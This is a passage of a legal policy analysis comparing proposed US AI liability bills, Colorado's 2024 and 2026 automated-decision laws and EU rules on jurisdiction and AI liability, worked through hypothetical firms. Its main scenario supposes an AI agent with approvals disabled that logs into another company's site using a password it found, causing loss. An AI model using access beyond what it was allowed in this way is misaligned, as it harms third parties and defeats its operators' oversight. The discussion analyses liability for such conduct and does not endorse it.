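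Under the bill, a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a victim claiming defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. Liability would not require intent. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes its test for developers as "failure to exercise reasonable care".

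S would probably argue that F could have built an agent that cannot use a password its customer did not supply. That is a better argument than failure to warn, since a warning would have gone to B and S would never have seen it. S's case also differs from that of the child with the toy car, because nothing in the agent broke. The agent completed its task in a way nobody wanted, and a court would have to decide whether that is a defect.

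B is liable as a developer only if it made a "substantial modification" or intentionally misused the agent contrary to its intended use. National Law Review describes a substantial modification as a deliberate change to the product's purpose, use, function or design that the developer did not authorise. B deliberately switched off approvals, which arguably changed the agent's function from supervised to unsupervised work. But F put the switch on the settings page, which looks like authorisation, so B would probably owe nothing even though it made the change.

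F can change that result by adding a sentence to its manual that forbids switching off approvals while the agent is online. Switching them off would then be unauthorised, and B may become liable alongside F. A court could hold them jointly and severally liable, which would let S collect the whole sum from either. F therefore has a reason to write broad prohibitions and rarely enforce them. The AI Act's opt-out for vendors that prohibit high-risk uses creates a similar incentive.

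Under an unusual provision of the bill, a deployer is liable in place of the developer if the developer is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction or cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The deployer then owes whatever the developer would have owed and can seek an indemnity from the developer, which is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. If the developer can pay and is a party to the case, the court must dismiss the deployer unless the deployer is liable in its own right.

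This protects S well, but it makes B's liability depend on F's finances, so a cautious broker would buy its agent from a large company instead of F. The rule also refers to "the developer", as if there were only one. If F is bankrupt and L is not, S would argue that B must pay in F's place, and B would answer that L is also a developer and can pay.

Two other phrases could cause trouble. The bill defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a product for their own use or a third party's. If B bought its copy of the agent outright, B arguably "owns" it and was a developer all along, which would make the rules on modification pointless for B. The drafters probably meant ownership of the underlying product. The summary's heading for developers' liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer". S is a business, but a pedestrian knocked down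 by a delivery robot may be neither. A court would probably let the pedestrian sue, since product liability has long covered bystanders, but adding one word would remove the doubt.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, so F could be liable for an agent that it priced and insured under the old law. That fits poorly with the bill's findings, reproduced on congress.wiki, that "unpredictable allocations of liability" endanger public safety and the finances of small businesses.

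### The Hawley–Murphy bill: agents that hack

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill covers only hacking. If the agent had instead sent S's customers false emails about S's finances, the bill would apply only if the agent had hacked into a system to send them.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a separate test for each group. An operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

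B operates the agent because it set the task and chose the settings. F would also be an operator if the agent ran on F's servers and F could stop it at any time. A laboratory testing its own agent would be both operator and developer, which would help a victim because there would be no other firm to blame.

The operator's test is harder to apply. If the English text has the structure that 葉 reports, it is unclear whether "recklessly" describes the agent or the operator. Software has no state of mind, so a court would struggle to decide whether an agent was reckless. If the word describes the operator, B must both know that damage will follow and be reckless about it, although recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk without being sure of the result. B knew that it had removed a check, but not that the agent would use a stranger's password. B would almost certainly escape liability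 if the test is knowledge, but might not if the test is recklessness and F had warned it that unsupervised agents sometimes log in where they should not.

F faces a greater risk of liability. Many agents that can browse the web and write code can also break into a poorly protected site, so F would find it hard to argue that it could not have known its agent might do so. Its defense would depend on the phrase "reasonable safeguards". F supplied a safeguard, but its customer could remove it with a click. S would argue that a reasonable safeguard against hacking is one that a customer cannot switch off, and F would reply that people can usually turn off safety features in other products too.

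Hawley described his plan as making firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than recklessness. F could then be prosecuted for ordinary carelessness, while B, which made the last decision before the harm, could be prosecuted only for recklessness. The difference matters because Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. A drafter could keep "should have known" for civil claims and require recklessness from both parties for crimes.

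B's settings are a poor guide to whether the agent hacked anyone, because they are permissions B gives its own software, and hacking depends on permission from S. Even if B had told the agent it could log in anywhere, the agent would still have lacked S's permission. The agent could also have broken B's rules without hacking, for example by opening a public site that B had asked it to avoid.

### The CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts

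Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to the title of her release, carried by Targeted News Service, the draft would hold AI developers accountable for harms "caused by their agents". Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

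The word "their" is ambiguous here. The agent is F's in the sense that F built it, and B's in the sense that B bought it, chose its settings and gave it the task. If "their" refers to whoever built the agent, F is liable however B changed the settings. If it refers to whoever is running the agent, F could argue that S has sued the wrong firm, and a law that makes only developers liable would then leave S with no defendant. L could make the same argument about F.

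"Easier" can also mean very different rules. Letting S sue without proving carelessness would move the whole $40,000 to F. Letting S use F's test records as evidence would help S only if the records showed F had been careless.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) concerns the most advanced, or frontier, models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act of July 2026 is separate and deals with abusive imagery. According to the summary in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft that followed the outline would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third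 parties.

A clause that makes a developer liable for a model's unintended actions has to make clear whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, the developer would be liable even when a criminal tells the model to carry out an attack, since the developer never intended that. If an action is unintended only when nobody wanted it, the developer would not be liable for the criminal's attack but would still be liable for an accident.

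S's case looks like an accident, but L could argue otherwise by describing the agent's conduct more broadly. B never intended the agent to log in with a stray password, but it did intend the agent to collect data from new sites without asking anyone. Under the broader description, L might escape liability, although its evidence of what B wanted might help S sue B. The clause should therefore tie "unintended" to the harmful act itself, here the login.

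A SAFE claim would probably be against L, because the bill covers frontier developers and F may not be one. L trained the model but did not give it a web browser or a password rule, and may not have known about B. If L's model is too small to count as frontier, S may have no claim under this draft.

| Text | Who is liable | For what | Fault S must show | Likely escape route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
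| AI LEAD Act | F and perhaps L; B if it modified or misused the agent, or if F can't pay | Harm from a defective product | No intent, but a defect, a missing warning or a broken promise | F: no better design was feasible. B: it used a setting F offered, and F can pay |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operator and developer | Hacking | B: knowledge, perhaps recklessness. F: poor safeguards and reason to know the agent could hack | B: it did not know. F: its safeguards were reasonable |
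| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm that its agent causes a third party | Probably less than now | Perhaps that the agent was no longer F's |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer, probably L | A model's unintended action against a third party | No intent | Perhaps that a user intended the action |

### Who was in control?

A bill that made whoever had "control" of the agent liable would still be ambiguous, because all three firms controlled something. B controlled whether the approvals were on, F decided that customers could turn them off, and L's training shaped how readily the model uses a password it finds. If the agent ran on B's computers, only B could have stopped it that night. The EU's Product Liability Directive, however, counts the ability to supply updates as control, which suggests that F had it.

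A bill would be clearer if it specified the kind of control. "The person able to stop the agent while it was acting" identifies B, or F if F hosts the agent. "The person who determined which safeguards a customer could disable" identifies F. Each phrase leaves out somebody who could have prevented the harm, but the firms would know in advance which of them should buy insurance.

### Should developers carry the risk?

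The main argument for developer liability is that F can fix the problem once for everybody. Suppose 400 brokers run the agent without approvals, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a loss like S's. The expected harm is $400 a year per broker, or $160,000 in total. Keeping the approvals on would cost each broker $5,000 in staff time, so none of them will do it to avoid an expected harm of $400. F could block the use of stray passwords for $100,000, and would save money by doing so if it were liable.

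Making the brokers liable could produce the same fix. Each would pay up to $400 for a safer agent, and F needs only $250 from each. But the brokers would have to know the risk and be able to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, and most of them probably can't.

Senators at the September hearing wanted both makers and users to be liable, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, though he also praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations. His two positions are compatible if the common law applies while Congress decides.

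The figures can also support the opposite conclusion if each broker could limit the agent to a list of approved sites for $100. That would cost $40,000 in total, much less than F's fix would cost, but a broker that is never liable has no reason to spend even the $100. F can deal with this by making the list compulsory in its own product, but anyone who downloads L's weights can remove whatever L adds. The case for developer liability is therefore much stronger for a firm that hosts its agent, or at least controls its updates, than for one that has published a model and can no longer change the copies.

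Opponents also worry about the industry. Most Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China, and Reason argues that Hawley's bills would set American AI and the economy back. National Law Review reports complaints that the AI LEAD Act's standards are too vague to guide anyone, and adds that it is hard to identify a defect at the time of sale in a product that keeps learning. That last problem mainly affects product liability. A rule about the harmful act, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, would not require S to identify a defect, but it would give F and L less opportunity to show that they had been careful.

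Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025), which covers AI agents, calls for more study of how to combine approaches to protect the public and encourage responsible innovation. The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule already combines two of them by making the developer liable first and the deployer liable only as a fallback.

S still has to find out whose agent it was. Its records might show only a correct password and an internet address belonging to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended at the hearing that developers preserve agents' written reasoning so that others can trace what the agents did. A liability clause could support that by presuming against an operator that kept no record, much as the EU directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. But S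 would have to identify the operator before using the presumption.

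## Dividing liability between developer and deployer: Colorado's two laws

S needed a law that made somebody liable. If a law makes both F and B liable, it also has to settle how much each pays and who bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. Colorado has passed two laws on developers and deployers, and only the later one addresses these questions.

Suppose F also sells a tool that ranks résumés, and B uses it to hire staff in Denver. The tool ranks older applicants too low, and B rejects a group of them.

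### The 2024 act: the same duty for both firms

SB 24-205, as the Colorado General Assembly amended it in May 2024, required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. Only the developer's duty was limited to risks from the tool's "intended and contracted uses".

Either firm could have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so that the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. F would have gained it mainly by documenting the tool, and B by running a risk-management programme and assessing the tool's impact. But the text gave the presumption to a firm that "complied with this section", and the section began with the duty of reasonable care. Read literally, this required F to show reasonable care before a court would presume it. The drafters must have meant only the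 paperwork duties, which they could have listed.

The act had no rule for dividing responsibility between the developer and the deployer, so the state could have penalised both over the same tool. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the rejected applicants would have had to sue under ordinary discrimination law.

None of these provisions ever applied. The act was due to start on 1 February 2026, but an August 2025 law delayed it to 30 June 2026, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes how legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the act.

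### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a federal court to block the act. It argued that the discrimination provisions would force developers to redesign their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred viewpoints, according to National Law Review. It based its claims on free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on states' power to burden interstate trade. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case, in the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

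The parties then asked for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on 27 April (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI would seek an injunction once the attorney general finished writing rules.

Lawyers and reporters disagree about whom the pause protects. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes a general halt covering violations up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction. Jenner & Block describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. It is also unclear whether the pause carries over to the replacement law. According to Baker McKenzie, the pause lasts until the attorney general has made rules under the 2024 act "or any successor legislation", but the ban on investigations refers to the Colorado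 AI Act.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the suit could delay the new law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, which was xAI's main target, but the company could still object to the disclosures the law requires.

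### What the 2026 act requires

Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the bill drew on six months of work by a task force the governor had convened. Ogletree Deakins notes that the bill dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments.

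The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, requires F to tell B what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its known limitations are. B must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If B rejects an applicant, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". L probably has no duties under the act, which covers makers of components designed or marketed for such tools and excludes a maker without "actual knowledge" that its component ended up in one. L therefore has little reason to ask what F is building.

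Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a firm can cure a violation, he must give it notice and 60 days to do so before acting, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This helps a firm that has honestly misread a vague clause, but B could also skip the notices it owes until the attorney general writes to it. The act funds only two-fifths of a full-time post at his department. The cure period expires in 2030 and does not apply to the applicants' own discrimination claims.

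The act also leaves a gap when a deployer does not run the tool itself. If a staffing agency runs F's tool and sends B a shortlist, the act does not make clear which of them must notify applicants. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law concedes that the act does not explicitly cover this situation and asks who should be responsible. Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft rules extend duties to midstream developers.

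Those rules could also make B responsible when F fails to supply information. The act requires B to disclose details of the tool and its data only as far as F has supplied them. But according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an employer that cannot give the principal reasons for an adverse result would be in breach, so it could not use a tool whose vendor cannot explain its outputs.

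### How much influence counts

The 2024 act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, defined broadly as anything that helped make the decision and could change the outcome. The 2026 act covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

Suppose B's recruiter sees a low ranking, spends an hour on the application and rejects it because the applicant lacks a licence. The ranking counted under the 2024 act because it could have changed the result. It probably counts under the 2026 act only if it did change the result, although that act gives "ranking" as an example of how an output affects an outcome.

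The Department of Law proposed two ways to define a trivial, or "de minimis", factor. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling. Under the second, it is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", so the ranking could count as de minimis because the recruiter's own evidence played "a significantly larger role". The October draft chose the second, more lenient test, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission by the US Chamber of Commerce. That test brings back "substantial factor", a phrase the legislature had just repealed, with a narrower meaning. A factor can be less than substantial without being trivial, so a court could decide that the rule departs from the act.

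Both versions presume material influence if the recruiter saw the ranking and the decision matches it. Crenshaw objects that this applies even when the recruiter reached the same conclusion independently, and so penalises accurate tools. B could rebut the presumption by showing that its recruiter had reviewed other substantial evidence, so in practice B mostly has to keep records. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups instead asked for stronger rules.

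Under the same test, F is liable for discrimination only if its tool materially influenced the decision, so a record of careful human review helps F as well as B.

### When the developer is liable

In a suit under state discrimination law, F is liable only to the extent that B used the tool in a manner F "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough, so if F's salespeople pitch the tool for choosing whom to promote while the contract forbids that use, F is still liable. Colorado's wording is better in this respect than the AI LEAD Act or the AI Act's opt-out, under which a ban in the small print might be enough to protect the developer.

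F could also argue over the word "manner". Suppose F's manual tells employers to read every application, but B automatically rejects the bottom half. F is liable if the manner of use is "hiring", but may not be if it is "hiring without review".

Two related clauses apply only if the developer met its documentation duty. One preserves B's liability for uses F did not intend, and the other lets F keep an indemnity for them. F's exemption has no such condition, so F could supply no documentation and still escape liability for a use it never marketed. Repeating the condition in the exemption would have prevented this. B might also argue that its liability for that use is not preserved, because F broke its duty. B would probably lose, since nothing in the act removes a deployer's liability in the first place.

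Retraining also matters less in deciding who counts as a developer. If B retrained the tool on its own past hires and made the bias worse, the 2024 act would have made B a developer, because the change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under the 2026 act, B remains a deployer unless it changes the tool's purpose, but the court can consider the retraining when it divides the fault.

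### A $1 million award

Suppose a court awards the rejected applicants $1 million and finds F 30 per cent at fault and B 70 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the applicants can collect the whole sum from either firm, which can then recover the other's share. Under shared fault, each firm owes only its own percentage. The table assumes that F can always pay.

| B's money | Rule | Applicants receive | F pays in the end | B pays in the end | Who absorbs the shortfall |
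|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | Nobody |
| Enough | Shared fault | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | Nobody |
| $200,000 | Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | F: $500,000 |
| $200,000 | Shared fault | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Applicants: $500,000 |
| None | Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | F: $700,000 |
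| None | Shared fault | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | Applicants: $700,000 |

The choice of rule therefore matters mainly when one firm cannot pay. Joint liability gives F a reason to check that its customers have money or insurance, but F might simply refuse to sell to small ones. Shared fault lets F price its product according to its own mistakes, but leaves any unpaid share of the loss with applicants, who chose neither firm. Several US states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault exceeds a threshold, often half. Under that rule, F would owe only $300,000 even if B could not pay, while B would have to cover F's share if F could not pay.

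Colorado's act allocates fault "among deployers and developers based on their relative fault" and does not create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". A general Colorado statute, section 13-21-111.5, already limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault in cases of injury to people or property, except where defendants consciously conspired. It is debatable whether a discriminatory rejection counts as such an injury.

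The bill the Colorado General Assembly received on 1 May said "other law", which was later changed to "existing law". The change may have been meant only to reassure people that the bill created nothing new. But if Colorado later made employers jointly liable for discrimination, F could argue that only law existing in 2026 counts.

The act also does not settle who pays F's share if F is partly at fault but exempt because B used the tool in an unintended way, so B might owe $700,000 or the full $1 million. The applicants could rely on a clause that bars apportioning liability to a claimant unless existing law allows it, though the clause seems mainly meant to stop defendants from blaming the victim.

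### Which indemnities are void

Suppose B's contract with F requires B to indemnify F against all claims about the tool. If B can pay, the indemnity would move F's $300,000 to B. The 2026 act makes some indemnities void, but law firms describe the scope of the ban differently. Holland & Knight (2026) and Ogletree Deakins say it covers indemnities for a party's own discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes indemnities for a party's "own violations" as "completely voided", and those violations could include a failure to send notices.

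The statute supports the narrower description. It voids a term only if the term protects a party from damages that result from its own acts "in violation of" Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. B's promise to cover F's $300,000 is therefore void if the applicants won under state law. The clause does not void a promise to pay F's penalty for missing documentation or to cover damages under federal discrimination law. The applicants could bring state and federal claims over the same rejection, so one indemnity could be void for part of a judgment and valid for the rest.

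Some points remain open:

- The clause voids "the provision", not just the part of it that covers discrimination. Read literally, B's general indemnity would be void for data breaches too. Adding "to the extent that" would have prevented this.
- The ban covers promises to "defend" as well as to indemnify. If B promises to pay F's lawyers and F wins, there was no violation, so F might not know until the verdict whether the promise was valid.
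- The clause refers to damages "pursuant to this section", but the act creates no new right to sue. F could argue that all damages arise under other laws and that the ban never applies. A court would almost certainly reject that, because it would leave the ban with no effect.

The ban does not apply to F if B used the tool in a way F never intended and F met its documentation duty, so F can still make B pay in that case.

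### Caps, silent statutes and insurance

Vendors also limit their exposure with liability caps. Suppose F's contract caps what it owes B at one year's fees, $50,000. Under shared fault, the applicants collect $300,000 directly from F, and the cap does not bind them because they never signed the contract. Under joint liability, they might collect the whole $1 million from B, which could then recover only $50,000 from F and would bear the other $950,000. It is unclear whether Colorado's ban would void the cap, because a cap is not an indemnity but the ban also covers terms that have "the effect of" holding a party harmless.

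Where a statute does not assign liability, contract terms such as caps and indemnities usually determine who pays. The AI Act lets contracts allocate obligations when a firm rebrands a high-risk system. The written agreements it requires with suppliers must cover information and help, but need not cover who bears a loss. L and F could therefore satisfy the rule with an agreement that puts every cost on F. SB 1047 and the 2023 FAIRR Act would have restricted some of these terms, but neither became law. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to measure how often vendors obtain caps or indemnities. Published standard terms show only what a vendor asks for first.

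Colorado expressly allows firms to insure against these liabilities. F can no longer shift its liability to B through an indemnity, but it may be able to get similar protection by requiring B to buy a policy that also covers F. But insurers can exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Job discrimination usually falls under a separate employment policy, so B would need to check that policy for similar wording. If that policy excludes automated decisions and B cannot pay the award itself, the applicants could recover as little as $300,000.

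## Setting territorial reach: gaps between jurisdictions and choice of forum

Colorado's rules on shared fault and indemnities matter only if Colorado law applies. If F is in Texas, B is in Kansas and a rejected applicant is in Denver, a court must first decide which state's law applies, and each party will argue for the law that suits it best. Supporters of uniform rules often say they will stop forum-shopping, while opponents of strict rules warn that companies will leave.

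### Three choices and the evidence for them

| Choice | What would show it | What exists for AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant picks a court | Lawsuits cluster in courts with favourable rules, and move when the rules change | Only predictions |
| A firm picks where to establish or launch | Firms move, or hold back a product, after a law passes and for no better reason | Threats to leave California, and some products withheld from the EU |
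| A firm picks a regulator | Firms reorganise to come under a more lenient authority | Only predictions, though data protection offers a precedent |

US patent litigation provides good evidence of how plaintiffs choose courts. In 2015, patent owners filed more than 40 per cent of the country's patent suits in one federal district in eastern Texas. That share fell sharply after the Supreme Court restricted the choice of court in *TC Heartland* (2017). No AI statute has yet produced enough lawsuits for a similar test.

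### Output used in the Union

A firm that moves abroad is still subject to the AI Act if it sells in the EU. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any provider that markets a system in the Union, wherever it is based, and any deployer located there. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

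The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains that without that clause, a European company could hire a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system abroad and send back only the results.

The clause can also reach firms that never intended their output to be used in Europe. Suppose F sells its résumé-ranking tool only in the United States. A New York recruiter uses it to draw up a shortlist and emails it to a client in Paris. The output is now used in the Union, so on the article's wording F is a provider under the Act. The recital is narrower, because it refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and F did not intend that. A court might well follow the recital, but F would be relying on an explanatory note to limit the wording of an article. Adding "intended" to the article would have settled whether the Act covers F.

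The output clause mentions systems but not general-purpose models, so L comes under the Act only if it places its model on the EU market. L can try to avoid that by using its licence to exclude the Union from the model's distribution and use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if that exclusion is clear and F still builds the model into a system and sells that system in the Union, F becomes the provider of both the model and the system. F would then have to provide documentation for a model it did not train.

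### Who supervises whom

The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. This power also covers systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems and some that would otherwise go to the AI Office, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems from financial institutions.

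If a developer builds a résumé-ranking tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises the tool. If another firm builds the same tool on that model, national authorities supervise it, but supervision moves to the AI Office if the developer buys the firm. A large group could therefore change its regulator by buying or selling a subsidiary. Nobody has shown that a firm has done so, and the AI Office has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

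The wording is also unclear for companies that heavily modify another company's model. If F fine-tunes L's model with more than a third of the original training compute, F becomes the provider of the modified model as well as the system. F could argue that it "developed" both and therefore falls under the AI Office's supervision. A national authority could respond that L developed most of the model.

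F gains little by moving between member states, because each national authority can act on tools sold in its own territory. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, however, a manufacturer reports an exploited vulnerability to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to the national response team of the country where it has its main establishment, which is where it "predominantly" takes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. If F's engineers are in Prague, its lawyers are in Dublin and its head of security approves every fix from Seattle, the main establishment may be impossible to identify. The Act then uses the EU country where F has the most employees.

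The national team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries in exceptional circumstances, so it matters a little which country's team that is. But F has little reason to move, because any member state where it sells the product can enforce the Act's security requirements.

The precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives a company's main establishment much more weight. The national authority where a company has its main establishment leads on its cross-border cases. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's. Authorities differ in severity. The Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million after other countries' regulators objected. But many technology companies had moved to Ireland long before the GDPR applied, partly for its low corporation tax, so their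 presence there doesn't prove they chose it for its regulator.

Google's case is better evidence. On 21 January 2019 France's data protection authority fined the company €50 million. It found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions and that Google therefore had no lead authority. The next day Google's Irish company took over legal responsibility for European users' data, a change Google had announced the month before. Google may have had other reasons, but the change gave it grounds to claim that Ireland's authority should supervise it.

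### The AI Liability Directive

The EU's main attempt to reduce differences in compensation for AI harms was the European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which warned that, without common rules, businesses and victims would face "27 different liability regimes". It estimated that harmonisation would raise the value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 per cent. That figure is a prediction from an economic study done before any such rules existed.

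The proposal was limited to claims based on fault and mainly changed how victims could prove them. A court could order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If the victim proved the defendant's fault and met some other conditions, the court would presume that the fault had caused what the AI did, though the defendant could rebut this. Each country would still have defined fault and decided which losses counted. Fernandez (2023) pointed out in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* that victims could also have relied on more favourable national rules.

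The Commission listed the AI liability proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement, and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave MEPs another reason in April, saying that the directive would not have produced uniform rules because member states implement directives "in different ways" (Kroet, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, 2025). That is a good argument for a regulation, which applies directly, but the Commission has not proposed one.

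Supporters of the proposed EU AI liability rules blamed their withdrawal on pressure from the technology industry, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The timing lends this some support, because the announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects had looked poor before then. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "big reluctance by the Council", according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Poland, however, wanted to continue work on the file while it chaired the Council in early 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

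Parliament's legal committee decided in December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court. In the October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a complete set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But fines under the AI Act would not compensate C.

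### The same loss in Lyon and Munich

Suppose F is a Dutch company and its assistant now places orders itself. F never tested how the assistant behaves when the price feed freezes. One morning the feed freezes, the assistant keeps buying, and C loses €20,000. C has a contract with B but not with F.

Under EU rules, claims between people who have no contract with each other are normally governed by the law of the country where the damage occurred. If C lives and banks in Lyon, that is probably France. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, even if the damage is purely financial, so C can claim the €20,000 from F by proving that F's carelessness caused the loss. C can also rely on F's breach of its contract with B, such as a broken promise to test the assistant. But since a 2024 ruling by France's highest civil court, F can then invoke the limits in that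 contract. If the contract caps F's liability at €12,000, C may recover no more than that by this route.

If C lives and banks in Munich, German law probably applies. The main German negligence rule protects life, health, property and similar rights, but does not cover purely financial loss. So C would usually have to show that F broke a law meant to protect people like C, or harmed C intentionally and immorally. German courts sometimes let an outsider benefit from someone else's contract, but generally not if the outsider has an equivalent claim of its own, as C has against B.

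So C should sue B in Munich, and German contract law helps by presuming that a party in breach was at fault. The difference between the countries matters most if B is bankrupt, because C could then recover up to €20,000 from F in Lyon but probably nothing in Munich.

The withdrawn directive would not have closed this gap. In Lyon, C might have benefited from its presumption about causation, although for a system that isn't high-risk the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove. In Munich, C would still have had no recoverable loss, so the presumption would not have helped. If C had placed the order on the assistant's advice, the directive might not have helped in either city, because a recital suggested that it did not cover damage caused by a human decision.

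C can also choose to sue F either in the Netherlands, where F is based, or where the damage occurred. The choice should not change which country's liability law applies, because all EU courts except Denmark's use the same rules to select it. But each court follows its own procedure for obtaining documents, and Dutch law gives a party with a sufficient interest a right to inspect specified records. C, in Lyon, might therefore sue in Amsterdam under French law to see F's test logs. This is a good reason to expect claimants in AI cases to choose courts for access to documents, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

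Verfassungsblog illustrates national differences with two judgments. Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret in 2014, while a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that a government fraud-detection system violated the right to private life. Neither judgment proves much about C's chances, because the German claimant wanted access to personal data and the Dutch case was against the state.

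Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, predicted that withdrawing the directive would lead countries to write their own rules, and cited German legislation on automated driving and an Italian AI bill. Italy passed its law that September. But Bertolini thought keeping the directive unchanged would be worse, because it would preserve the uncertainty and make better legislation harder to pass. Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator answering to the victim. That would not help C either, since investment advice is not on the high-risk list.

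The difference is larger outside the EU. If F's program destroys family photographs, a customer in Lyon will be able to claim under the EU's strict product liability rules once France has implemented the revised directive. The equivalent law in London probably doesn't cover standalone software, although it may cover an AI-enabled fridge, according to a July 2026 legal statement summarised by Clyde & Co. A London customer would have to rely on a contract or prove negligence.

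### Doing business in California

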